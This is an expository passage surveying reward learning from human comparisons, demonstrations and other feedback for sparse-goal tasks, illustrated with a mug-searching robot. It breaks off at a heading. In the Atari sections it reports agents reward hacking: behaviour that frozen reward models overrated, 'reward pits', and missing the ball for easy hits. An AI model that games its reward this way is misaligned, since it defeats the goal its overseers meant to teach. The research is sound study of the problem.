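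Fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better for the robots than fitting it to the true total reward of each clip, but neither method was consistently better in the games. Showing people single frames instead of clips would have required many more answers. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame, partly because people needed a moment to understand what was happening in even the shortest clip.

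These results are strong evidence that a few hours of comparisons can convey a goal that somebody already knows how to state, but weaker evidence that comparisons can convey a goal that nobody can state. On the standard tasks, the contractors had fairly exact rules, such as preferring whichever one-legged robot moved further right and breaking ties by height. The three new behaviours, including the backflip, are closer to goals of this second kind, but the researchers gave that feedback themselves. Each result with human feedback on a standard task also comes from a single training run.

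### When neither clip contains the mug

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose between clips according to the reward in each. Christiano and colleagues encouraged this by telling the contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness". Judging clips this way causes trouble in a search task. If the only reward is for finding a mug and neither clip shows the robot finding it, both clips have earned 0 and the answer should be a tie.

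Christiano and colleagues noticed such ties in games with sparse rewards, where their simulated teacher answered strictly by reward. The ties never made up a large majority of the answers, and they were still informative as long as they were not too common. With an untrained search robot, nearly every comparison would be a tie. If the robot finds a mug in 1 of every 100 episodes of 500 steps, about 1 in 2,000 clips of 25 steps contains a success, and 700 randomly chosen comparisons have about an even chance of including none. A reward model fitted to 700 ties would learn to score all clips equally.

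Real people would probably not call all these pairs ties. In the racing game *Enduro*, an untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by accident, so the written reward is hard to learn from. Contractors comparing clips tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed the one trained on the score. The contractors had been told to judge what happened in the clip, but they evidently also considered what was likely to happen next.

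Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned this into a different account of how people choose. They call the usual assumption the *partial return* model, because it counts the part of the return that falls within the clip. In their alternative, people judge by *regret*, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V\*(s) be the average return of the best possible policy from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The regret of one step is

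regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. If luck plays no part, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, as the potentials did in the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, and leave

regret of clip = V\*(start) − [reward earned in the clip + V\*(end)]

The probability formula stays the same, except that the clips' negative regrets replace their total rewards.

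Suppose the robot loses 1 for every step until it finds the mug, which is 12 steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the mug and ends 10 steps away. In another it takes two steps in the opposite direction and ends 14 steps away. It doesn't find the mug in either clip, and both earn −2, so under partial return people would prefer each clip 50% of the time. The first clip has a regret of −12 − (−2 − 10) = 0, and the second has a regret of −12 − (−2 − 14) = 4. Under the regret account, people would prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

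The tie disappears here because delay reduces the return. If the robot earned 1 for finding the mug after any number of steps, with no discount and no step limit, wandering away would have zero regret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that starts 48 steps from the mug and spends 25 steps walking away from it has a regret of about 0.24.

In a search, a rater's judgement also depends on what the rater knows. A person with a floor plan can see that the mug is in the study and may mark the robot down for trying the kitchen, while a person watching through the robot's camera would probably approve. The full definition of regret allows for this because V\* and Q\* are averages over what might happen, so a sensible decision has no regret even if it turns out badly. If the rater treats the mug's location as a matter of luck, trying the more likely room first can be the best behaviour wherever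 the mug turns out to be.

### The delivery-grid study

To find out which account fits real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. It also gained 1 for a coin and lost 1 for a roadblock. The workers learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Knox and colleagues removed people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

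They then calculated the average cross-entropy loss of each account on answers not used in the fitting. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. This means that partial return typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the answer a person actually gave, and regret about 57%. Regret describes the choices better, but both accounts leave most of what determined them unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in reward earned, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

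The choice of account also affected what an agent learned. Knox and colleagues divided the answers into groups of different sizes and fitted a reward to each group. With about 18 to 90 comparisons per group, the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With about 180 or more, both accounts always did so. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected specifically to improve partial return's performance. Without that batch, partial return produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

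The workers in the study could see the whole map and knew the exact reward, so they could judge whether the van was heading the right way. This limits how well the study applies to object search, because a person watching a clip from an unfamiliar house can't see how far the robot is from the mug. The best route in the game was hard to find from most squares, which should have counted against the regret account, but that account still did better.

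Knox and colleagues also showed that preferences based on partial return can lose information needed to infer a reward. Suppose a risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe one earns 0. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average, but if the prize were 9, the safe action would be better. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so no number of her answers can show which action is better. If she sometimes makes mistakes, their frequency can reveal the size of the differences. Answers based on regret distinguish the two cases even without mistakes, because they reflect the quality of the decision.

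Other accounts lie between these two. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes *bootstrapped return*, which adds the reward in the clip to the reward the person expects after it. The paper shows that a program designed for this account can recover the person's goals even if that expectation is wrong. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a version that requires people to understand how the current policy behaves, which may be easier than knowing the best possible behaviour. It also reports that most work still assumes partial return.

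Button-press scores raise the same problem, because methods make different assumptions about what a score means. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in tests with simulated feedback, successful learning depended critically on whether the feedback matched the method's assumption.

### Learning from the wrong account

If people judge by regret, most reward models rest on a false assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what such a model learns. Both accounts add up some quantity over each clip and put the difference into the same formula. A program that fits this quantity to people's answers will find whatever they were using, regardless of what the programmer calls it. If they were using regret, the reward model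 learns the *optimal advantage*:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is regret with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every other action.

Using it as a reward turns out to be mostly harmless. An agent that collects 0 at every step has made the best choice every time, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward. It can also make learning much easier. Adding a potential-based reward with Φ = V\* to the true reward gives, on average,

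r + γ·V\*(s′) − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = A\*(s, a)

If people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, their answers therefore contain the ideal potential, which a programmer can't write without already having solved the task. The mug robot would learn at each step whether it had made a good move, without having to find the mug first. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect comparisons can help an agent reach a sparse goal as well as define it.

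The follow-up tested this in small grid worlds. Agents learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward, but the fit used 100,000 error-free comparisons from a simulated teacher. With fewer comparisons, the missing zero becomes a problem again, because the best action in each state should have a reward of exactly 0 and an imperfect fit may put it slightly above or below. If the rewards around some loop of moves add up to more than 0, the agent can repeat the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent looks for the quickest way to end the episode.

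Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs by comparing agents that treated the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the highest-rated action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. Knox and colleagues recommend extending clips that reach the end of an episode with extra steps whose reward is fixed at 0. A constant added to all the other steps then no longer cancels out, so the comparisons contain some information about where zero is. Adding these steps moved the best actions' values closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. An object-search robot would need a correction like this because it decides when to stop.

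Taking the highest-rated action directly avoids the problem and makes the final stage of reinforcement learning unnecessary. *Contrastive preference learning*, a method built on the regret account, fits the policy directly to people's answers, without a reward model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses it for that reason. For a search robot, both approaches rely on people having judged behaviour in situations similar enough to those the robot meets in a new house.

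*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reaches a much less reassuring conclusion. It assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return and that the reward model scores each state by itself. If people compare single moves from the same starting state, then with unlimited comparisons the fitted reward equals the optimal value function V\* plus a constant. The agent then earns reward for being in a promising state, even if it does nothing there.

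In their example, an agent has to pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, it returns to a starting state that usually takes a long time to leave. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is even M/20, the agent can maximize the learned reward by staying there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. The proof covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and his co-authors expect the same problem wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a promising state is easy to stay in. Object search fits because finding the mug ends the episode, while the robot can stand in the kitchen until time runs out.

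The two results are compatible. Suppose again that each step gives a reward of −1 and that the robot is standing in the kitchen, 6 steps from the mug. If V\* is used as the reward, the robot gets 6 more for every step it stays there than it would at a spot in the hallway 12 steps from the mug. If A\* is used, standing still scores −1 per step, and only moving towards the mug scores 0. A reward model needs the action, or at least several successive images, as input to distinguish entering the kitchen from being in it. A model that scores single camera images can't do this, however good the answers are.

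The wording of the question also matters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to test whether they could steer people towards the partial return or regret account. Showing people each clip's reward or regret moved their preferences towards the corresponding account, as did training them to calculate it. The effect of reward training carried over to a new game, but the effect of regret training did not, possibly because calculating regret had tired people out. However, the preferences of people with no such training fitted the regret account better than those of trained people fitted partial return.

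Changing only the question had smaller effects, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the shift was not statistically significant. Both questions led to better learned rewards than "Which path do you prefer?" when the program used the matching account. For the mug robot, asking about decisions also lets people answer when neither clip contains a mug.

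## When the agent never reaches anything worth comparing

People can compare only what the agent has already done, which creates a circular problem. An untrained mug robot's early clips show it turning on the spot in the hallway, bumping into the wall and stopping at random. No clip shows a kitchen counter, so the reward model never learns to score counters highly. The learned reward therefore doesn't steer the robot toward the kitchen, and the next clips show the hallway again.

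Ibarz, Leike and colleagues described this circularity in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a year after Christiano and colleagues published the method. They also pointed out that comparisons carry little information for the time they take. At the paper's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, people provide a few hundred bits an hour, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A person playing an Atari game picks one of 18 actions about 15 times a second, which could carry up to 225,000 bits an hour. Most of those actions are predictable, so the real figure is much lower, but a recording of the game also shows the agent places it would not have found by itself.

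### Atari games with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues therefore gave their agents demonstrations as well as comparisons. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine plays of each game. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the five recordings come to about 20 minutes of play. Training then went as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares pairs of 25-step clips from its play, each lasting 1.7 seconds.
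3. The program fits a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The agent trains on the recordings again, now with the reward model's predictions attached.
5. The agent plays for 50 million steps and learns from the predicted rewards, while the annotator keeps comparing new clips and the program keeps refitting the reward model.

The recordings stay in the agent's memory during the last step, and part of the training pushes the agent to rate the expert's action above the alternatives.

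The experiments covered nine games. Six of them, including *Pong*, *Enduro* and *Qbert*, had featured in the 2017 work. Ibarz and colleagues added *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* because agents without demonstrations do very badly in them. They compared four setups:

- imitation of the demonstrations, with no comparisons
- comparisons, with no demonstrations
- demonstrations and comparisons
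- demonstrations and comparisons, plus comparisons that the program generates automatically

The program generates the automatic comparisons by pairing each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as better. With 500 initial pairs, this gives 1,000 extra comparisons without taking any human time.

Each setup with comparisons ran on four schedules, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 answers. At 750 answers an hour, the longest schedule takes about nine hours and the shortest about an hour and a half. A simulated teacher gave most of the answers. Human contractors gave answers only in the third setup, on the two longest schedules.

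In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, even with 6,800 answers. In *Hero*, they did no better with more answers. Demonstrations helped greatly in all three games and in *Qbert*, where an agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule outperformed one with no demonstrations and the longest schedule. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single play, was enough for a clear improvement.

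Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Agents given demonstrations, automatic comparisons and 3,400 answers had a higher relative score in their worst game than the median score of agents given 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. In *Enduro*, however, demonstrations hurt performance, because the expert played it poorly and the agents could easily do better.

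Agents that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games, with only about 1,000 comparisons. The table gives average scores in the three games that are hard to explore. The agents in the last column had the automatic comparisons and 6,800 answers from the simulated teacher.

| Game | Expert's recordings | Agent with demonstrations and the true score | Agent with demonstrations and comparisons |
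|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

Both agents stayed far below the expert in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the agent trained on comparisons scored only about a third lower than the one trained on the true score. Most of the gap to the expert therefore had a cause other than the missing score, probably the difficulty of the game.

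The failure of comparisons alone is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated teacher gave all the answers in that setup. It called a tie when neither clip contained any points, which happened in a large share of pairs in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. A person might have preferred the clip in which the character was heading towards the key. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) makes the same objection to simulated teachers in general, and suggests that such a teacher could judge clips by a trained agent's estimate of future reward. This would be closer to the regret account of how people choose, but someone would first have to train an agent that can do the task.

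### Why comparisons did harm in *Private Eye*

In *Private Eye*, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent perform much worse than it did with imitation alone. The automatic comparisons removed the problem. Ibarz and colleagues note that agents struggle to beat imitation in this game even with the true score, but they don't explain in detail why the comparisons hurt performance.

A likely reason is that a reward model fitted mostly to ties has learned very little, yet it still scores every step. The code then rescales these scores to a fixed spread, so even meaningless differences become large enough to affect the agent. An agent that has already learned a good route from the recordings may abandon it for steps that the reward model happens to score higher. The automatic comparisons are never ties, so they push the reward model to score the expert's route above the places where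 the agent gets lost.

For a mug robot, we could likewise record a few searches by people and count every clip from those recordings as better than the robot's early wandering. This assumes the recordings are good. In *Breakout*, a game where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the expert never used the strong tactic of sending the ball behind the wall, and automatically preferring the expert's clips lowered the agent's score.

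### When people try to guide the agent

People can reward progress before any points appear, which helped in *Enduro* in 2017 and could give them an advantage over the simulated teacher in games that require exploration. In the 2018 experiments, however, contractors' answers led to better results than simulated ones only in *Beamrider*. They were about as useful in most games and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

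Ibarz and colleagues found from the answers that the annotator did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But this preference created what they call "reward pits", situations that score well in themselves and trap the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. The mug robot, for example, might get stuck in the kitchen doorway.

This closely resembles the failure that Marklund and his co-authors later derived for people who judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it. The reward model in the Atari experiments received several successive images, which gave it some information about movement. It didn't receive the agent's action, because including it had not improved performance. A short run of images therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will distinguish reaching a place from already being there.

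In other cases, people wanted something different from what the game's designers wanted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors marked clips down when the character died, although the score has no penalty for dying. The agent became passive, which helped it avoid dying but not find a key. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Judged by game score, these agents failed, but that is partly because the score doesn't measure what people were teaching them.

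Contractors also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at this rate to the simulated teacher's answers, performance changed little in most games but suffered badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. That fits the shortage of informative answers in the game, since a few wrong answers can outweigh the few that give information about the goal.

### Keeping people involved

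Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the comparisons stop, by freezing the reward model from their most successful run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one trained alongside a changing model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it did much worse. As training continued, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model scored too highly.

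While comparisons continue, an annotator can mark down reward hacking once it appears often enough in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during ordinary training, especially when the answers contained many errors. Freezing did the most damage in the three games that are hardest to explore.

The agents also depended heavily on their demonstrations, which got them past the hard exploration without making them good explorers. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the pressure to imitate the expert, performance fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In the games that relied most on demonstrations, scores dropped to zero when the recordings and the agent's own images were slightly misaligned in the area where the program had covered up the score.

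### Using comparisons to choose where to explore

Another remedy is to keep human judgements out of the reward altogether. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE. People's comparisons determine where the agent explores next, and the agent learns how to get around from its own experience. The researchers hoped this would let the method tolerate careless or occasional answers from untrained people.

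The task has to be one of reaching a known goal state, such as a position in a building or a particular arrangement of blocks. Each round of training has five parts:

1. A person sees two states that the agent has reached, together with the goal, and says which is closer to it.
2. The program fits a network, the *goal selector*, to these answers. It estimates how far any state is from the goal.
3. The program picks a promising state from those the agent has reached. Torne and colleagues call it a *breadcrumb*.
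4. The agent uses its current policy to go back to the breadcrumb, then takes random actions from there.
5. The program adds the new experience to its records and retrains the policy by hindsight relabelling.

The rounds continue even if no person is available, because the selector can keep estimating distances for new states. Suppose the mug robot practises in one house and the goal is the counter at the far end of the kitchen. After a few rounds it has reached the hallway, the bathroom and the kitchen doorway. People say the doorway is closest to the counter, so the robot usually returns there before taking its random actions. Some of those actions take it into the kitchen, which gives people a closer state to choose next time.

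If d(s) is the estimated distance from state s to the goal, the comparisons should follow

P(person says s₁ is closer) = exp(−d(s₁)) / [exp(−d(s₁)) + exp(−d(s₂))]

and the chance of choosing state s as the breadcrumb should be

P(s) = exp(−α·d(s)) / Σ exp(−α·d(s′))

where the sum runs over all the states reached so far. The minus signs matter. In the published version, the formula for fitting the selector has no minus sign. If its "greater than" symbol means "preferred", as it does elsewhere in the paper, the fitted number is higher for states closer to the goal. But the text describes the number as a distance, and the formula for choosing breadcrumbs has a minus sign, so the two formulas together would send the agent to the worst states. Either formula can be corrected by changing one sign, and the version above treats d as a distance throughout.

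Suppose the estimated distances are 1 for the kitchen doorway, 2 for the hallway and 4 for the bathroom, with α at 1. The program picks the doorway 71% of the time, the hallway 26% and the bathroom the rest. With the wrong sign, it would pick the bathroom 84% of the time. α sets how much the program relies on the selector. When α is 0, the program ignores the comparisons and picks all three places equally often.

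The policy takes both the current state and a destination as input. In the simplest case, if the robot was in state s, took action a and later arrived at state g, the training program treats a as the right action in s for anyone who wants to get to g. It then adjusts the policy to maximise

Σ log π(a | s, g)

over all such examples. No reward model enters this formula.

A demonstration can train both networks. The policy can imitate its actions, and the goal selector can treat every later state as closer to the goal than every earlier one. A 50-step demonstration then supplies 1,275 comparisons.

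### How well it worked in simulation

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, with a simulated teacher answering the comparisons. In Four Rooms and Maze, the agent moves a point around walls. In the other four, a robot arm has to push a puck past obstacles, open three parts of a kitchen in order, stack three blocks, or build a small castle from four blocks.

The table shows the distance to the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Scales differ between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In the third column, a reward model learned from comparisons trains the policy, as in the 2017 method. The next two columns use written rewards, and the last uses hindsight relabelling with no extra exploration.

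| Task | HuGE | Reward from comparisons | Sparse reward | Dense reward | Relabelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 7.63 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Building a castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

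HuGE clearly outperformed learning a reward from comparisons in all six tasks. Training on a dense reward did as well as HuGE or better in the maze, but it failed in the block tasks. That reward was a simple formula that Torne and colleagues had not tuned, and the simulated teacher used the same formula to answer comparisons. So HuGE made better use of an imperfect formula than ordinary training did, although a carefully designed reward might have narrowed the gap.

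The most relevant alternative to HuGE also returns to earlier states and explores from there, but it chooses the least-visited states instead of using human feedback. Torne and colleagues tested it only in Four Rooms, where it ended at a distance of 0.13. In an illustration with nine rooms, it searched all the other rooms before reaching the right one, while HuGE went there much more directly. This is a good reason to expect human guidance to save time, but the other five comparisons don't separate the effect of guidance from the effect of returning to earlier states.

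The goal selector also reduced how much human help was needed. In an older method, dynamical distance learning, people choose a state for the agent to aim at, and the program learns no general rule from their choices. In Four Rooms, HuGE needed 40% fewer answers than this method when people answered every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer when they answered every 500. At the longest interval, three of the older method's four runs failed altogether. Asking for five comparisons at a time worked about as well as asking for 100, but asking for only one made learning much slower.

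### A crowd of annotators and a real robot

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues also collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries, who used a phone or a computer. They asked each person for about 30 answers, which took less than two minutes, and the full set took roughly three hours of work. The agent learned faster from these answers than from the simulated teacher's. It also did better with them than with around 1,600 answers from four people, so using many different annotators did no visible harm.

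The participants were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers. A third had a college degree, and another 39% had a graduate or professional degree. More importantly, the instructions listed the three things the robot had to open and included a video of a successful attempt, so people could judge progress by counting how many were open. Someone watching an agent search for a mug in an unfamiliar house has no such list and no video of the right route.

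Smaller groups of annotators gave 660 answers for Four Rooms and 2,780 for pushing the puck, and the agent learned both tasks. Four Rooms episodes last 50 steps, a tenth of the limit in the usual object-search tests.

Torne and colleagues then trained a small mobile robot with an arm directly in the real world on two tasks, using camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. It learned to pick up and place socks with 130 comparisons, over about 20 hours according to the main text or about 30 according to the appendix. It learned to draw a letter U with 150 comparisons over about 6 hours. One person answered the comparisons in each task.

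Both robots began with five imperfect demonstrations, which trained the policy and the goal selector before any comparisons, so the small numbers of answers don't show how well comparisons work alone. The tasks were also short. The sock task took two choices, where to grasp and then where to drop, and a drawing took 12 steps. The drawing task does show the appeal of the method, because nobody had written a formula for how well a drawing matches a U. Two people scored the results from 0 to 10 instead.

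### Do wrong answers only cost time?

Torne and colleagues claim that bad answers can slow HuGE down but can't bias the policy. If people wrongly send a mug robot to the study, it loses time there but learns a correct route to the study, and its training doesn't teach it that the study is the goal.

They tested this in Four Rooms by adding random noise to the distances that the simulated teacher compared. The start is about 1.6 units from the goal, and the centres of neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart. If a noise level of 1 applies separately to each state, the teacher wrongly ranks two states 0.5 apart about 36% of the time. With this much noise, the goal selector ended up with three peaks, only one of which was at the goal. HuGE explored around all three and still reached the goal, but took longer. The researchers also tried stopping updates to the selector when the agent had reached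 only the second room, and the agent still succeeded eventually.

These results support the claim for random errors in a small, fixed building, but they don't cover errors that many people share. Random errors partly cancel as answers accumulate, but if everyone believes that the mug is in the kitchen when it is in the study, more answers reinforce the selector's mistake. The formula for choosing breadcrumbs gives every state some chance of being chosen, so in theory the robot still returns to the study. But with α at 1, a state that the selector places 5 units further away is 148 times less likely to be chosen, and one 10 units further away is about 22,000 times less likely, so the return can take long enough to be hard to distinguish from failure.

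The claim also depends on random actions finding something new from the breadcrumb. This is easy in Four Rooms because it has open space and nine possible moves. If the next useful step requires 20 correct actions in a row, a good breadcrumb doesn't help much. Torne and colleagues had a similar problem in the drawing task, where a wrong stroke stays on the board, so they had to keep the random exploration short.

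"Unbiased" has a narrow meaning here as well. The relabelled examples come from what the agent did, including its detours. If the robot circled the hallway twice before entering the kitchen, the training program treats those circles as part of the way to the kitchen. HuGE counts an attempt as successful if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends, so a moderate detour doesn't change the result, although it would lower the SPL. The comparisons also affect which places the robot visits, and so which routes it practises most.

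Finally, HuGE needs a correctly specified goal and an agent that can return to a breadcrumb. Both conditions hold when the robot trains repeatedly in one house with the mug in a known place. When every episode takes place in a different house, the agent has no earlier state to return to, and the people answering may not know where the mug is. HuGE also can't learn to search quietly from these comparisons, because people judge only which state is closer to the goal. It is protected against their wrong answers because they have no say in what the goal is.

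### Exploring where the reward models disagree

HuGE needs a known goal state, but a program can also use the reward model itself to guide exploration. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights. Where people have given plenty of relevant answers, the models tend to agree. Where they disagree, the program can expect to learn more from new clips. The method, called RUNE, therefore trains the agent on

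average of the three predictions + β × standard deviation of the three predictions

This bonus, unlike a novelty bonus, favours places whose value to people is still uncertain. Liang and colleagues started β at 0.05 and reduced it during training. Each prediction lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus can't exceed about 0.05 per step and matters mostly where the predicted rewards are nearly equal.

RUNE was tested on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with five runs each. In six of the tasks, its bonus was added to PEBBLE, which begins with a phase of exploration without rewards. In all seven, agents with the bonus and half the comparisons did at least as well as agents with the full number and no bonus. With 500 comparisons, the bonus raised the success rate from 80% to 100% for closing a door and from 86% to 99% for closing a window. With 2,500 comparisons, it raised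 the rate for unlocking a door from 64% to 80%.

With only five runs, some of these differences are small. A single failed run would produce the 80% for closing a door. The teacher was also simulated. If nearly all its answers are ties, as in a failed mug search, the three models can disagree about an unseen kitchen only because of their random starting weights, and the bonus no longer reflects what people want.

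Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, say more generally that such a bonus doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach distant parts of a large environment, and that most preference-based methods don't attempt tasks of this kind. Their method, LOPE, keeps a collection of whole episodes that an annotator has preferred. It updates the policy to earn more of the task's ordinary reward, then adjusts it to visit the same areas as the preferred episodes. The annotator compares new episodes with those in the collection and replaces old ones with better ones as the agent improves. Like HuGE, LOPE uses preferences as a guide, but it takes the goal from the written reward instead of a chosen state. It needs no separate reward model, but it still depends on the agent producing an episode that is somewhat better than the rest.

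People can also guide exploration while the agent is running. In *GUIDE* (2024), 50 people gave feedback in real time. In a treasure-finding game, guided agents learned to see more of the map during the first ten minutes than an unguided agent, but later they explored at similar rates. *CueLearner* (2025) fits a model to people's relative feedback and uses it to adjust the agent's proposed actions. It reports that this method guided exploration in sparse-reward tasks with a limited number of human labels.

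### Feedback from brain signals

Some researchers have tried to get judgements without asking people for an answer. When a person sees a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response, which electroencephalography (EEG) can record through electrodes on the scalp. A program can learn to detect this response, but not very reliably, so using it as feedback is a useful test of how well exploration tolerates noise.

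In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019), people watched a simulated robot drive around obstacles to a fixed point. The robot acted once every 1.5 seconds, so 1,000 judgements took about 25 minutes. The brain-signal detector was right 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the person, where guessing would give about 50%. Akinola and colleagues used the detector's output to train a rough policy, rather than as a reward. The rough policy learned to choose actions that people would probably approve of. It drove the robot in some of the early episodes, and less often as training went on, while a second policy learned from a sparse reward. The rough policy only had to reach the goal often enough for the second policy to learn from its successes.

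Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, refined this by asking for a judgement only when the program was unsure about an action. They tested it with six people on a simulated arm that had to reach around an obstacle, using at most 1,000 judgements. The arm learned the task with signals from four of them. The other two people's signals were of no use, because the detector read them correctly only about 51% of the time. A written reward for approaching the goal also failed completely, because the arm kept pressing towards the goal and couldn't get over the obstacle.

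In these experiments, as with HuGE, wrong signals wasted time early in training but didn't change the goal. However, the robots' search was much easier than searching for a mug. The navigating robot knew the distance and direction of its goal, and Akinola and colleagues kept the goal in the same place because they thought 1,000 judgements would be too few for a moving one.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) made a decoded brain signal part of the reward. A simulated robot arm had to move a can past obstacles. It received a sparse reward for success, plus a reward at each step that was higher when the detector estimated a lower probability of error. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 0% with the sparse reward alone and 54% with a dense written reward. The results varied widely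 between runs. The brain signals came from an existing recording of 12 people watching other robot movements, so nobody was reacting to this arm. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from a reward as noisy as a decoded brain signal, but it doesn't test whether people watching the arm would notice the right mistakes.

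## What has been tried in simulated houses

The robots in the brain-signal experiments worked in one fixed scene. In a house, the rooms, the furniture and the request can all change between attempts. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used a very large amount of human feedback to address this variety. They trained their agent in the Playhouse, a simulated home full of toys and household objects. People tell the agent to fetch, stack or push things, and ask it questions about what is in the rooms. Nobody wrote a reward for these requests, because there are many ways to phrase each one and many ways to carry it out.

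### Marking progress in the Playhouse

In the first set of recordings, one person (the *setter*) gave instructions and another (the *solver*) carried them out. The agent first learned to move and talk by imitating the solver. People then gave it instructions in five-minute sessions. In some sessions, a second person watched, took over the controls when the agent was clearly failing, and handed them back once the task was done.

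Raters then watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint, skipping backwards and forwards as they liked. They put a positive mark on any moment when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. Their guidance used the example of putting an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each deserved a positive mark, while picking up something else, wandering into another room and knocking things over each deserved a negative one.

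The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total about 30,400 hours. Most episodes had a single rater.

Abramson and colleagues chose marks over the usual pairs of clips because two sessions in the Playhouse have too little in common. If the agent builds a tower of books in one and counts bananas in the other, a rater has no obvious way to say which went better. Starting both sessions from the same situation helps only briefly before they diverge, and a real robot can't easily put a house back as it was. With marks, a rater in effect compares two moments of the same session.

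This suits the mug robot, since a rater can mark entering the kitchen as progress even if the recording ends before the robot finds a mug. But a rater who skips ahead and sees where the mug is may judge the search unfairly, as a rater with a floor plan might.

### From marks to a reward

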